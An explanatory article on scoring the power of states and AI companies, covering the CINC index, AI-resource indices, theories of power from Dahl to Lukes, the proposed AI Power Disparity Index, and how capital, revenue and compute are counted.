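# Scoring the relative power of states, companies and other actors

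## What a power score is

A power score is a number that rates how much an actor, such as a government, an AI developer or a chip maker, could affect what others do. Whoever builds the score counts things the actor has (money, soldiers, computer chips, legal powers) and often combines the counts into one figure so that readers can rank the actors. Scholars of international relations have tried to measure the power of states since the early 1900s. Scores that rate states by their AI resources are recent, as are attempts to rate companies in the same way.

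The older question behind these numbers is who would prevail in a dispute. The political scientist Karl Deutsch defined power in 1968 as "the ability to prevail in conflict and to overcome obstacles", and *Reconsidering Power in International Relations* (Akgül and Renda, 2020) lists this among several definitions. Scholars ask the question about the past and governments ask it about the future, so a score that suits a scholar can mislead a policymaker. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) points out that states in a great-power competition have to know who is winning, but that a policymaker looking for tools that will work abroad is asking a different question from a scholar who wants to explain major wars.

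The newer question is who could shape how AI develops. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that if a few people choose the goals of AI systems that run across the economy, government and the military, they could end up making all the important decisions about the future. It counts this risk among the most pressing problems in the world. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, argues that there is no balance of power between AI firms and the American state, as shown by the falling-out between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. The consulting firm BCG (2026) warns chief executives that the United States and China are building increasingly incompatible AI technologies, and that companies elsewhere may soon have to choose between them.

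### Actors, dimensions and indicators

An actor is whatever the score rates: a state, a company, an institution or a person. A dimension is one kind of resource or position that the score includes, such as compute or authority. Dimensions are hard to observe directly, so the score's builder picks an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for the dimension. For instance, the number of AI chips a company owns can stand in for its compute. A composite index is one number calculated from several indicators. The standard guide to making one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Its definition also requires the index to be based on "an underlying model" of what it is meant to measure, a condition that builders often skip.

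Six dimensions cover most of what matters for power over AI. Three of them are stocks that an actor can build up over time. Capital is the money an actor can spend or invest. Amazon is strong in capital, as one of the large American cloud companies. The five largest will spend a projected $600–700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Compute is the stock of chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts 81 percent of AI-oriented data centre capacity in three countries and 93 percent in ten. Meta is strong in compute, and its Hyperion campus in Louisiana is among the largest single sites on that study's map for 2030. Talent is the supply of people who can do the work. BCG's indicators for it include each country's share of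 the world's top 2,000 AI researchers, and the firm credits the American lead in AI largely to talent and capital.

The other three depend on an actor's position relative to others. Authority is the recognised right to make and enforce rules. The European AI Office, the European Union's regulator for general-purpose AI models, can demand information from developers, test their models itself and order a model off the market. Chokepoint control is the ability to deny others an input that they need and cannot soon replace. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that train and run nearly every leading AI model, and *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the think tank TRENDS, treats its position as close to a textbook case. Attention is the ability to reach people and influence what they believe. Google has a great deal of it through its search engine and YouTube. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026)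 calls a near equivalent narrative power, which works through media, social platforms and communication systems.

There is no standard list of what a power score should include. BCG uses capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute, but not authority, attention or chokepoints. *The Digital Gorilla* divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. An actor's position can differ greatly between two scores simply because they use different lists.

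### The Composite Index of National Capability

The most used academic index of state power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from Correlates of War, a long-running academic project that collects data on states and their conflicts. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first version in 1972, for major powers only, and in 1988 Singer described its extension to all states. The current release, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* reports about 1,200 Google Scholar results for "CINC score" since 2000 and says it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use the index. CINC has a mixed record of predicting who wins conflicts.

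CINC has six components, two for each of three aspects of a state. Total population and urban population describe its people, iron and steel production and energy consumption describe its industry, and military expenditure and military personnel describe its armed forces. The calculation takes three steps. For each component, add up the figures of all states in a given year. Divide each state's figure by that total, which gives the state's share of the world. Then average the six shares:

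CINC = (sum of the state's six world shares) ÷ 6

Suppose the world had only three countries, Arden, Belmar and Corvia. The shares are in brackets.

| Component | Arden | Belmar | Corvia | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total population (millions) | 50 (0.25) | 100 (0.50) | 50 (0.25) | 200 |
| Urban population (millions) | 40 (0.40) | 40 (0.40) | 20 (0.20) | 100 |
| Iron and steel (million tons) | 30 (0.30) | 60 (0.60) | 10 (0.10) | 100 |
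| Energy (million tons of coal equivalent) | 100 (0.50) | 80 (0.40) | 20 (0.10) | 200 |
| Military spending ($ billion) | 60 (0.60) | 30 (0.30) | 10 (0.10) | 100 |
| Military personnel (thousands) | 200 (0.20) | 500 (0.50) | 300 (0.30) | 1,000 |
| **CINC** | **0.375** | **0.450** | **0.175** | **1.000** |

Arden's shares add up to 2.25, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.375. Belmar scores higher, even though Arden spends twice as much on its military, because Belmar has more people, steel and soldiers, and each of those counts as much as military spending.

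Every composite index normalises, weights and aggregates its indicators in some way. Normalisation converts indicators in different units to a common scale. CINC does this by turning tons and soldiers into shares, which causes errors of its own. A weight is the number by which the builder multiplies each normalised indicator, and in CINC every weight is one sixth. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the results, which in CINC is a sum.

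Because the scores always add up to 1, one country's score can rise only if at least one other's falls. If Belmar raised its steel output from 60 to 160 million tons and nothing else changed, Belmar's score would rise to 0.483 and Arden's would fall from 0.375 to 0.350. CINC measures a state's relative position, so its score can fall even when its own resources haven't shrunk.

It also means that one wrong figure can badly distort a score. Version 3.01 of the data corrected a single entry out of some 72,000. Someone had entered the size of Russia's armed forces in 2000 as 15,200 thousand instead of 1,004 thousand, and the correction cut Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. Correlates of War warns users that the quality of the data varies greatly between states and years, and that quirks in each of the six series limit comparison over time.

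### Scores built on AI resources

CINC counts a data centre only through the energy it uses, and it does not count companies at all. That was reasonable in 1972, but it fits the AI industry badly. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, by Rishabh and Shreeti, reports that the industry's largest firms are based in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The Netherlands has about 18 million people and is not a major steel producer or military power. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), says that population and military size are giving way to compute capacity and access to data as measures of power.

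Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, go furthest in replacing the old components. They propose to measure a nation's power in AI by its total computing capacity, in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations per second), and by how many frontier models (the most capable of their time) it has in the latest generation, in the last three generations, and in all generations. They compare this to air forces, in which a small fleet of the newest fighters would fare well against a larger fleet of old ones. The measure is notional, and they have not calculated it for any country.

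*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives the United States 68.1 out of 100 and China 59.4. Its index has seven dimensions. Research and industry each carry 20 percent of the weight, technical performance and talent 15 percent each, and AI for science, policy and governance, and social impact 10 percent each. Every indicator is scaled between a fixed low and a fixed high value, so a country's score does not depend on who else is in the sample, unlike in CINC. Industry contributes 3.6 points to the American lead of 8.7, and policy and governance contributes another 3.6 despite carrying half the weight, while China leads by 2.9 points on social impact, which covers how widely people use AI. Readers who think mature regulation adds little to a country's power should therefore treat the overall gap with some caution. The index is meant to measure AI development, and reading its scores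 as power is a further step. Li and Yin also concede that it does not fully capture the surge in large models in 2024.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use a broader mixture of indicators in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier AI developer but still influences how others deploy, buy and regulate the models. They score every jurisdiction except the European Union from 0 to 10, and each of the nineteen scores is the plain average of six clusters of indicators. Many of the indicators are world rankings, rescaled so that first place earns 10 and last place 0. France scores highest and Kenya lowest.

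| Cluster | France | Taiwan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| General economic weight | 7.28 | excluded | 4.07 |
| Defence | 9.23 | 8.04 | 3.65 |
| Resource wealth and compute infrastructure | 5.42 | 6.49 | 0.56 |
| Diplomatic agility | 9.87 | excluded | 4.25 |
| Democracy and AI governance infrastructure | 7.85 | 5.74 | 3.17 |
| Participation in international AI governance | 9.24 | 0.00 | 4.82 |
| **Composite** | **8.15** | **5.07** | **3.42** |

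Chips, data centres and AI models all fall in the third cluster, which makes up a sixth of the total. Diplomacy makes up another sixth, and half of that cluster is membership of the UN Security Council. Unlike Germany, France has a permanent seat, and 0.83 of its 1.05-point lead over Germany comes from the diplomacy cluster.

Taiwan is the odder case, because it has the highest score of all nineteen for resources and compute but comes thirteenth overall. The sources publish no separate figures for Taiwan on two clusters, so its composite averages the other four, including a zero for taking part in international AI governance. Schwab and colleagues keep the zero on the ground that Taiwan's exclusion from governance bodies is a real limit on its standing. That is defensible, but if they had dropped this cluster too, Taiwan would score 6.76 and come sixth, just ahead of Canada. They built the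 composite to check that their sample spanned a wide range of jurisdictions, so Taiwan's exact place hardly matters for their purpose, though it would matter a good deal to a reader who took the table for a ranking of power.

Work on actors other than states has not yet produced a comparable table. Rishabh and Shreeti track the AI giants' growing share of market value, capital spending and revenue in their home economies, but do not combine these into a score. *The Digital Gorilla* compares companies, states, the public and AI systems qualitatively as centres of power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of the power of AI actors but leaves its exact contents to a future panel of experts.

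### From concept to published number

The OECD handbook sets out an ideal sequence of ten steps for building a composite index. A choice at one step can undo work done at another.

1. Theoretical framework: define what the index should measure and what its parts are.
2. Data selection: choose indicators that are relevant, sound and available for every actor.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the gaps and record how reliable each estimate is.
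4. Multivariate analysis: check which indicators move together and which actors resemble each other.
5. Normalisation: put the indicators on a common scale and look out for extreme values.
6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each part counts and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: vary the earlier choices and see how far the scores and ranks move.
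8. Back to the data: take the score apart again to find what drives it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the result with other published measures.
10. Visualisation: present the result clearly and accurately.

Recalculating Taiwan's score without the zero is a small example of step 7. Step 1 is the hardest for anyone who wants to measure power. The handbook warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as when an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products that result. CINC consists almost entirely of inputs: people, steel, energy, money and soldiers that a state might use in a dispute. The middle-power score combines such inputs with a record of what governments have done, such as passing AI laws and signing summit statements. Whether either kind of indicator belongs in a measure of power depends on what power is and how it differs from the resources an actor holds.

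## Power and the resources behind it

Power is the capacity to change what happens, or to prevent a change, whether or not an actor ever uses it. The political theorist Steven Lukes, in the 2005 edition of *Power*, defines it at its most general as the ability "to make or to receive any change, or to resist it". Most writing on politics deals with a narrower kind, power over others, which is the ability to make them comply by limiting their choices. Power scores involve both. Judging who would prevail in a dispute means judging power over an opponent, while judging who could shape AI also means considering actors that might change its course without having to overcome anyone.

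Resources, influence, success and luck are easy to confuse with power. A resource, or power base, is something an actor could use to affect others, such as a stock of AI chips. Influence is the effect an actor actually has on what others do, though many political scientists use the word interchangeably with power. Success is getting what one wants by any route, and luck is getting it without trying. Suppose a chip maker wants a government to repeal an export rule. Its cash and its lobbyists are resources. If it could bring about the repeal by pressing for it, it has power over the government on that issue. If it does press and this changes officials' minds, that is influence. If the government was going to repeal the rule anyway, the chip maker is lucky. It succeeds either way, so an observer who sees only the repeal can't tell whether the cause was influence or luck.

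### Dahl's power relation

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not have done anyway. Most later work starts from this definition. The last condition matters most. A man who stands on a street corner and orders every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all do it, because they would have done so anyway, whereas a police officer who diverts the traffic does have power over them.

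Dahl thought it true but nearly useless to say that the President has power over Congress, unless one adds four things. The base consists of the resources the President can exploit, such as patronage, the veto and popularity with voters. The means are the acts that put a base to use, such as promising someone a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses the President can affect, such as whether Congress passes a bill. The amount is the change that A's act makes to the probability of a given response:

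M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in that way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does so if A does not act. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor asks him to read it and the chance doesn't change, M is zero and asking gives the professor no power over Jones. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead.

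The formula compares what B does when A acts with what B does when A does not, so it misses cases where B guesses what A wants and complies in advance. The political scientist David Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl changed the definition in 1976 to start from A's preferences, which made these anticipated reactions easier to include.

Later writers added domain, which is the number or importance of the actors subject to A's power. Dahl had already compared actors by how many people respond to them, but had not made this a separate part of the relation. In 1962 the economist John Harsanyi added the costs to A of exerting power and to B of refusing. A threat that would ruin the actor who carried it out is worth less than one that costs nothing, even if both would work. Dahl welcomed Harsanyi's addition, which had reached him too late for his 1961 book.

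In Dahl's scheme, a score like CINC measures only the bases of power. He wrote that a base is inert until someone exploits it, and he classed studies of the war potential of nations as studies of bases. Comparing bases is a way to compare power only if differences in bases produce differences in how others respond. That is often a reasonable assumption, but the score does not test it.

Power also varies by issue. Dahl describes a study in which he, James March and another colleague ranked 34 US senators by their apparent effect on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Only three of the eleven senators in the top group on foreign policy were also in the top group on tax. Half of the twelve in the top tax group, including Harry Byrd and Eugene Millikin, were in the bottom group on foreign policy. To give Senator Byrd a single score,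 a researcher would have to decide how much a tax vote matters compared with a treaty. Lukes points out that this is a value judgment and that any measure of overall power involves such judgments.

### The three faces of power

*Who Governs?*, Dahl's 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, examined who successfully started or blocked proposals in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Different people prevailed in each area, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that he had looked only at issues that came up for decision. An actor that can keep an issue off the agenda doesn't need to win a vote on it. This control over the agenda became known as the second "face" of power, with winning open conflicts as the first.

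Lukes added a third face of power in 1974. He argued that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they don't object. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) takes an example from the journalist Thomas Frank. Campaigners for repealing the US estate tax often said that repeal would help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the taxed assets and the very rich would benefit most. A farmer who supported repeal for that reason was not on the losing side of any visible conflict. This makes the third face hard to prove. Hayward and Lukes (2012) acknowledge in *Nobody to Shoot?* that a researcher has to infer it from a claim about what people would have thought and done if nobody had exercised power over them. The researcher also has to decide what people's real interests are, which critics have called arrogant.

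Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 definition already covers all three faces of power, because a council that never debates a proposal, or a voter who comes to want something else, is also doing what it would not otherwise have done. He therefore rejects the common textbook presentation of the faces as rival concepts, each broader than the one before. Lukes has since accepted that the definition covers them, but finds it too broad to guide research. Baldwin seems right about the definition, but the faces still help someone building a score see what an indicator will miss. A count of votes won, for example, measures only the first face, and it misses any proposal that nobody dares to make, because there is no record of it.

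In 2005 Lukes also gave up his earlier view that power over people always harms their interests, since seat belt laws and good teaching exercise power without doing so. He still holds that power must serve the interests of whoever has it. Baldwin objects that this requirement makes some obvious cases of power hard to analyse, such as the American escalation in Vietnam. It is better to leave interests out of the definition and find out case by case whom an act of power helped.

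### Two errors, and the war in Vietnam

The political philosopher Peter Morriss warned against equating power with either of two things that are easier to see. The exercise fallacy equates power with its exercise, so that an actor is powerful only when it acts and prevails. The vehicle fallacy equates power with whatever produces it, such as wealth or weapons. Both ideas come from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate even when nobody is drinking it. The alcohol it contains is the vehicle of that power, and the power is exercised when someone drinks the whisky.

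When the United States fought North Vietnam, it had far more of everything that CINC counts, including steel and soldiers. But it withdrew its troops in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975. Anyone who equated power with resources would have expected the United States to win. Lukes uses the case, along with postwar Iraq, to show that military superiority is not the same as power. Vietnam is not an isolated case, and *Why Strong Militaries Still Lose* adds the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan.

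North Vietnam's victory does not show that it was the more powerful of the two either. In 1972 the United States mined the port of Haiphong and closed it to shipping, and North Vietnam could do nothing of the kind to an American harbour. In early 1965 American officials expected South Vietnam to collapse within a year or so unless the United States did more. The United States did more, and South Vietnam survived for ten years. But the United States could not make the government in Hanoi give up its aim of ruling the whole country, at least not without more losses and expense than Americans would accept. In Dahl's terms, it had a large amount of power within some scopes and very little within the one that decided the war.

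Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what an actor can do across a range of normal conditions, from "ableness", which is what it can do in the conditions it actually faces. The United States had the ability to defeat armies much larger than North Vietnam's, but its ableness in the late 1960s was smaller because it feared Chinese intervention and faced growing opposition at home. Counts of steel and soldiers provide some evidence of ability, but a government that wants to know how a particular dispute will end needs to know about ableness.

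Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if resources are measured relationally. The power of money, for instance, depends on how much money other people have. CINC does this to a small extent by measuring each state's share of world resources. But a share of the world's steel doesn't compare a state with a particular opponent, such as Hanoi, whose willingness to keep taking losses was a resource that CINC doesn't count. An interview in *New Philosopher* also says that stubbornness can be a power resource, using the example of a bullied child who refuses to give way until the bully loses interest.

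Dowding's defence is good, but it requires the builder of a score to work out which resources matter in each relationship before the outcome is known. If the builder adds stubbornness to the list of resources only after Hanoi has won, the measure will fit every past war without helping to predict future ones.

### Powerful or lucky

The political philosopher Brian Barry asked in a title, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Lukes and Haglund report that he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. Decisiveness, like Dahl's M, is a difference between two probabilities, but it uses A's desired outcome in place of B's response.

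Suppose two AI companies, Dorn and Elling, are based in different countries, and each wants its government to drop a planned law. The probabilities are invented.

| | Dorn | Elling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without trying (luck) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chance of success if it tries | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Increase from trying (decisiveness) | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Dorn will nearly always get what it wants, and Elling will fail two times in five even when it tries, but Elling's efforts make twenty times as much difference. A score that counted favourable laws would put Dorn well ahead, mostly because Dorn's government already agrees with it.

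This still doesn't prove that Elling is the more powerful company. Dorn's decisiveness is low partly because it had a 90 percent chance of success from the start, which left little to gain. If Dorn's government turned against it, its lobbying might be very effective. Barry therefore bases power on all the situations in which others' preferences are unfavourable to an actor. The more opposition the actor could overcome, the more power it has. One year's results reflect only one set of preferences, which may have been favourable.

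The Senate study had the same problem. Dahl and his colleagues had no record of what senators did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator who took no position and just guessed which way the Senate would go would have looked very influential. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. States can be chameleons too, or they can happen to share interests with a powerful state. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but in Barry's terms that makes it luckier, not more powerful.

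Dowding extends the idea to what he calls systematic luck, in which some groups regularly get what they want without acting because of how society works. His example is capitalists. Politicians who face elections every few years avoid policies that might hurt the economy in the short run, so capitalists often don't need to intervene. Lukes and Haglund reply that an advantage this regular is not luck. They argue that investors constrain politicians by deciding where to invest, whether or not they mean to, and that investors' power differs between countries because of political choices, as a comparison with Scandinavia shows.

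They have a point about investment, because investing is something investors do and could stop doing. But Dowding's test is more practical because it looks at what happens when someone challenges the group's interests. A group that is only lucky will be unable to respond. A large AI developer that has never lost a fight over regulation may be powerful, or it may never have had a serious opponent, and its record before such a challenge fits both explanations.

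Inaction can also be a sign of either power or weakness. Lukes and Haglund note that the United States showed its power by *not* ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, when other countries wanted it to but could not compel it. An actor that nobody can compel could therefore get a low score if the score counts interventions.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

The proposal by Kim and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to build these ideas into a measure for AI. Its purpose differs from CINC's. According to Hayward and Lukes, Morriss gave three reasons for wanting a concept of power: practical (Barry remarked that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe), moral (to find out whom to hold responsible) and evaluative (to judge whether a society leaves people free). Kim and colleagues mainly have the last two in mind. They want to track how AI is shifting power so that the public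 can hold accountable the actors that gain from the shift.

They begin with four groups of actors:

- Academia trains researchers, evaluates AI systems and helps to set scientific priorities.
- Civil society, meaning the public and its organisations, supplies data, buys technology, and can audit systems or sue over them.
- The technology sector has money, data, compute, models and expertise. It can also fund research and lobby for favourable laws.
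- Government regulates AI, buys it, and funds research on it.

Power is a relation, so the index describes each pair of actors twice, once in each direction, which gives twelve ordered pairs for four groups. The power of A over B is a vector of six entries: bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A and cost to B. Degree is what Dahl called amount. The index includes domain only indirectly, through the number of actors subject to the power.

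Kim and colleagues describe some of these relations in words but do not publish a completed numerical vector. A vector for a chip supplier's power over an AI developer might look like this, with invented entries.

| Element | Chip supplier's power over an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Bases | Scarce advanced processors, and software that the developer's engineers already rely on |
| Means | Offering early delivery only to customers that sign a long contract |
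| Scope | Whether the developer signs a three-year purchase commitment |
| Degree | 0.80 with the offer, 0.30 without it: 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Cost to the supplier | Lost goodwill, and a stronger reason for the developer to design its own chips |
| Cost to the developer | Months of delay if it refuses, money tied up with one supplier if it signs |

The developer also has a vector over the supplier. Its bases might be large orders and a chip design team, and its means might be a threat to buy elsewhere. If that threat raised the chance of a price cut from 0.20 to 0.30, the degree would be 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.50 would not give the supplier's net power, because a price cut and a three-year contract are different responses.

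The last row of the table lists two costs because the proposal is unclear about which one it means. Its text defines the cost to B as the cost of complying with A's demands, but its diagram shows the cost of refusing them. A high cost of refusing makes the supplier stronger, whereas a high cost of complying makes it harder for the supplier to get its way.

Kim and colleagues recommend using the Delphi method to decide what the index should contain. Experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers after each one. The organisers would recruit people from all four groups, starting with their own contacts and then correcting any imbalance, such as too many people from large companies. Round 0 is an open discussion of whether the approach makes sense. From Round 1 onwards, the experts decide which actors to include, which indicators and data to use,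 how to handle gaps, and whether the measures are comparable at all. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity is especially useful here because some of the experts would have power over others. In an open meeting, people from community groups might defer to those from large companies.

Kim and colleagues reject as futile any attempt to give a single absolute figure for an actor's power over everyone else. They would instead publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair of actors, and a written report. But they are not entirely consistent. They defend indices in general because these turn a complicated subject into one easily read figure, and they accept that one could in theory add up an actor's vectors. They also say that the goal is not to reduce the index to zero, which makes sense only if the index is a number.

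Their early finding that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups has a more serious problem. Their evidence is cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are all changes in bases, so the argument comes close to the vehicle fallacy. Cheaper hardware and widely available models might help universities or governments just as much. The conclusion may well be correct, but it needs evidence that other groups now behave differently because of what technology companies want.

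They also limit the index to "episodic" power, meaning power that someone exercises. Read strictly, this leaves out a supplier whose customers have never dared to cross it. (They quote Max Weber's definition of power with "change" where Who Rules America's *Studying Power* has "chance". The difference matters here because a chance can exist without anyone taking it.) They acknowledge that one could expand the framework to cover agenda control and the shaping of preferences, but the six entries have no separate place for either.

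The choice of groups leaves further gaps. A chip supplier and an AI developer both belong to the technology sector, so the four-group version would have no entry for the relation in the table. It also wouldn't compare the United States with China, since both are governments. Kim and colleagues say that the final index could split the groups into individual actors. Even then, pairs are an awkward way to describe a government ordering a chip maker to stop selling to a third party, because the power relation involves all three.

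No scored version of the index seems to have appeared by December 2026, perhaps partly because of the work involved. Twenty companies and governments would make 380 ordered pairs, and each pair would need an estimate of degree for every response in its scope. Most scores start with money, chips and researchers, which are much easier to count.

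## Measuring capital, compute and talent

Even for money, chips and researchers, whoever builds a score must decide what to count and which actor to credit. These choices can reverse the order of two companies in a ranking or credit the same chips to three actors.

### Capital

An indicator of capital measures either a stock (an amount at one moment) or a flow (an amount over a period). A score that adds a company's cash to its annual revenue mixes the two and counts some money twice, because part of that revenue ends up as cash.

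| Indicator | Kind | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of a company | Stock | How little of it the company can turn into cash at once |
| Cash | Stock | Money the company could borrow or raise |
| Annual investment | Flow | What the company built in earlier years, and whose money paid for it |
| Revenue | Flow | The cost of earning it |
| GDP of a state | Flow | How little of it the government controls |
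| Sovereign wealth fund | Stock | How much of it the state could sell quickly |

Market value is the total price of a company's shares. The company can't spend that sum, but a high share price makes it easier to raise money. A company worth $1 trillion could raise $20 billion by selling new shares equal to 2 percent of its value.

Annual investment shows what companies do with their capital, but not how much more they could spend. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect the largest American technology companies to spend around $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of American GDP. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that such spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the buildout. Any large increase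 would probably have to come from savings, lenders or shareholders.

A company may be able to raise far more money than it owns. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, owed by other companies. In the largest deal, for $34.5 billion, a company set up solely for this purpose borrows from investors, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

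The lenders rely partly on backing from larger companies. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest protected portion pays 5.75 percent interest and the unprotected portion pays 8.5 percent, though some of that gap exists because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. A score that counted only Anthropic's cash would leave out this borrowing, but one that credited Anthropic with the full $50 billion would be too high, because some of the borrowing power belongs to Broadcom and Google. The lenders are also releasing the chip money in about sixteen stages, as the chips arrive.

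For states, the usual indicator is GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. A government controls only the part that it taxes or borrows, and most of that is already committed to pensions, salaries and other obligations. The managers of a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, can move money much more freely. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the Gulf were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion. The United Arab Emirates has a much smaller GDP than Germany, but a developer might find it easier to raise $20 billion in Abu Dhabi than in Berlin.

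An investment can inflate a capital score. If a fund buys $10 billion of shares from OpenAI, the fund's total assets stay the same, because shares replace cash, while OpenAI's cash rises by $10 billion. A table that lists both the fund's assets and OpenAI's cash then shows $10 billion more capital, although the two together have no more money to spend.

### OpenAI's revenue in September 2026

OpenAI first indicated that its annualised revenue for September 2026 was $70 billion. In October, it gave investors a figure about $20 billion lower for the same month (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). The first figure was higher because it counted sales through partners in full (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

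Cloud companies such as Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's models and share the proceeds with OpenAI. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes on an invented share of $30 to OpenAI. The sale adds $100 to OpenAI's revenue if it is counted in full, or $30 if only OpenAI's share is counted.

Annualised revenue also differs from revenue for the year. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* defines annualised revenue as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. A figure of $50 billion therefore means that OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion in September. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability* cites an expected total of about $40 billion for the whole of 2026. A builder could thus defend entering $70 billion, $50 billion or $40 billion for OpenAI in 2026.

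The lower figures are better for measuring capital, since OpenAI can't spend money that Microsoft keeps. OpenAI's higher figure of $70 billion is better for a comparison with Anthropic, which counts partner sales in full. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue for the year at more than $65 billion. A table with $65 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI shows Anthropic clearly ahead, but most of that lead comes from the difference in accounting. Under one rule for both, their revenues are close and their order is uncertain.

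Even a correct revenue figure is a weak guide to what OpenAI can spend. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, as Epoch AI reports. That is about $10 billion more than its expected revenue for the year.

### Compute

Chips differ widely in speed, so a raw count of them means little. The usual common unit is the H100 equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it from the number of 8-bit operations (simple, low-precision calculations) that a chip can perform per second at its peak:

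H100 equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking and software, all of which affect how much useful work a chip does. These omissions matter most for China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of computing power by rated speed, though perhaps not by real performance.

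Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI puts it at about 20 million, even though Stanford HAI used Epoch AI's data. The totals probably differ because Stanford HAI's data for the last quarter were incomplete. Its series grows by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. Both totals count chips sold, and new chips can take months to install. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the time.

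Power capacity, in megawatts, is the main alternative, and outsiders can estimate it from satellite images of a site's cooling equipment. But some chips do far more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* gives Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has less power, at 824 megawatts, but more computing capacity, at 1,019,000 H100 equivalents. Analysts also have to check whether a power figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole site, which needs 20 to 50 percent more for cooling and other overheads.

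The number of data centres is the easiest indicator to find but the least useful. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but warns that these counts ignore size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the New Carlisle site alone.

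### Who has the chips in Abilene?

Oracle owns the chips in Abilene, OpenAI uses them, and they are in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion. Its estimate of the site's compute rose from 127,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025 to 1,019,000 in November 2026, so a score a year out of date would miss most of the compute. About a quarter of the current figure comes from the last two of the site's eight buildings, and Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that those two were ready.

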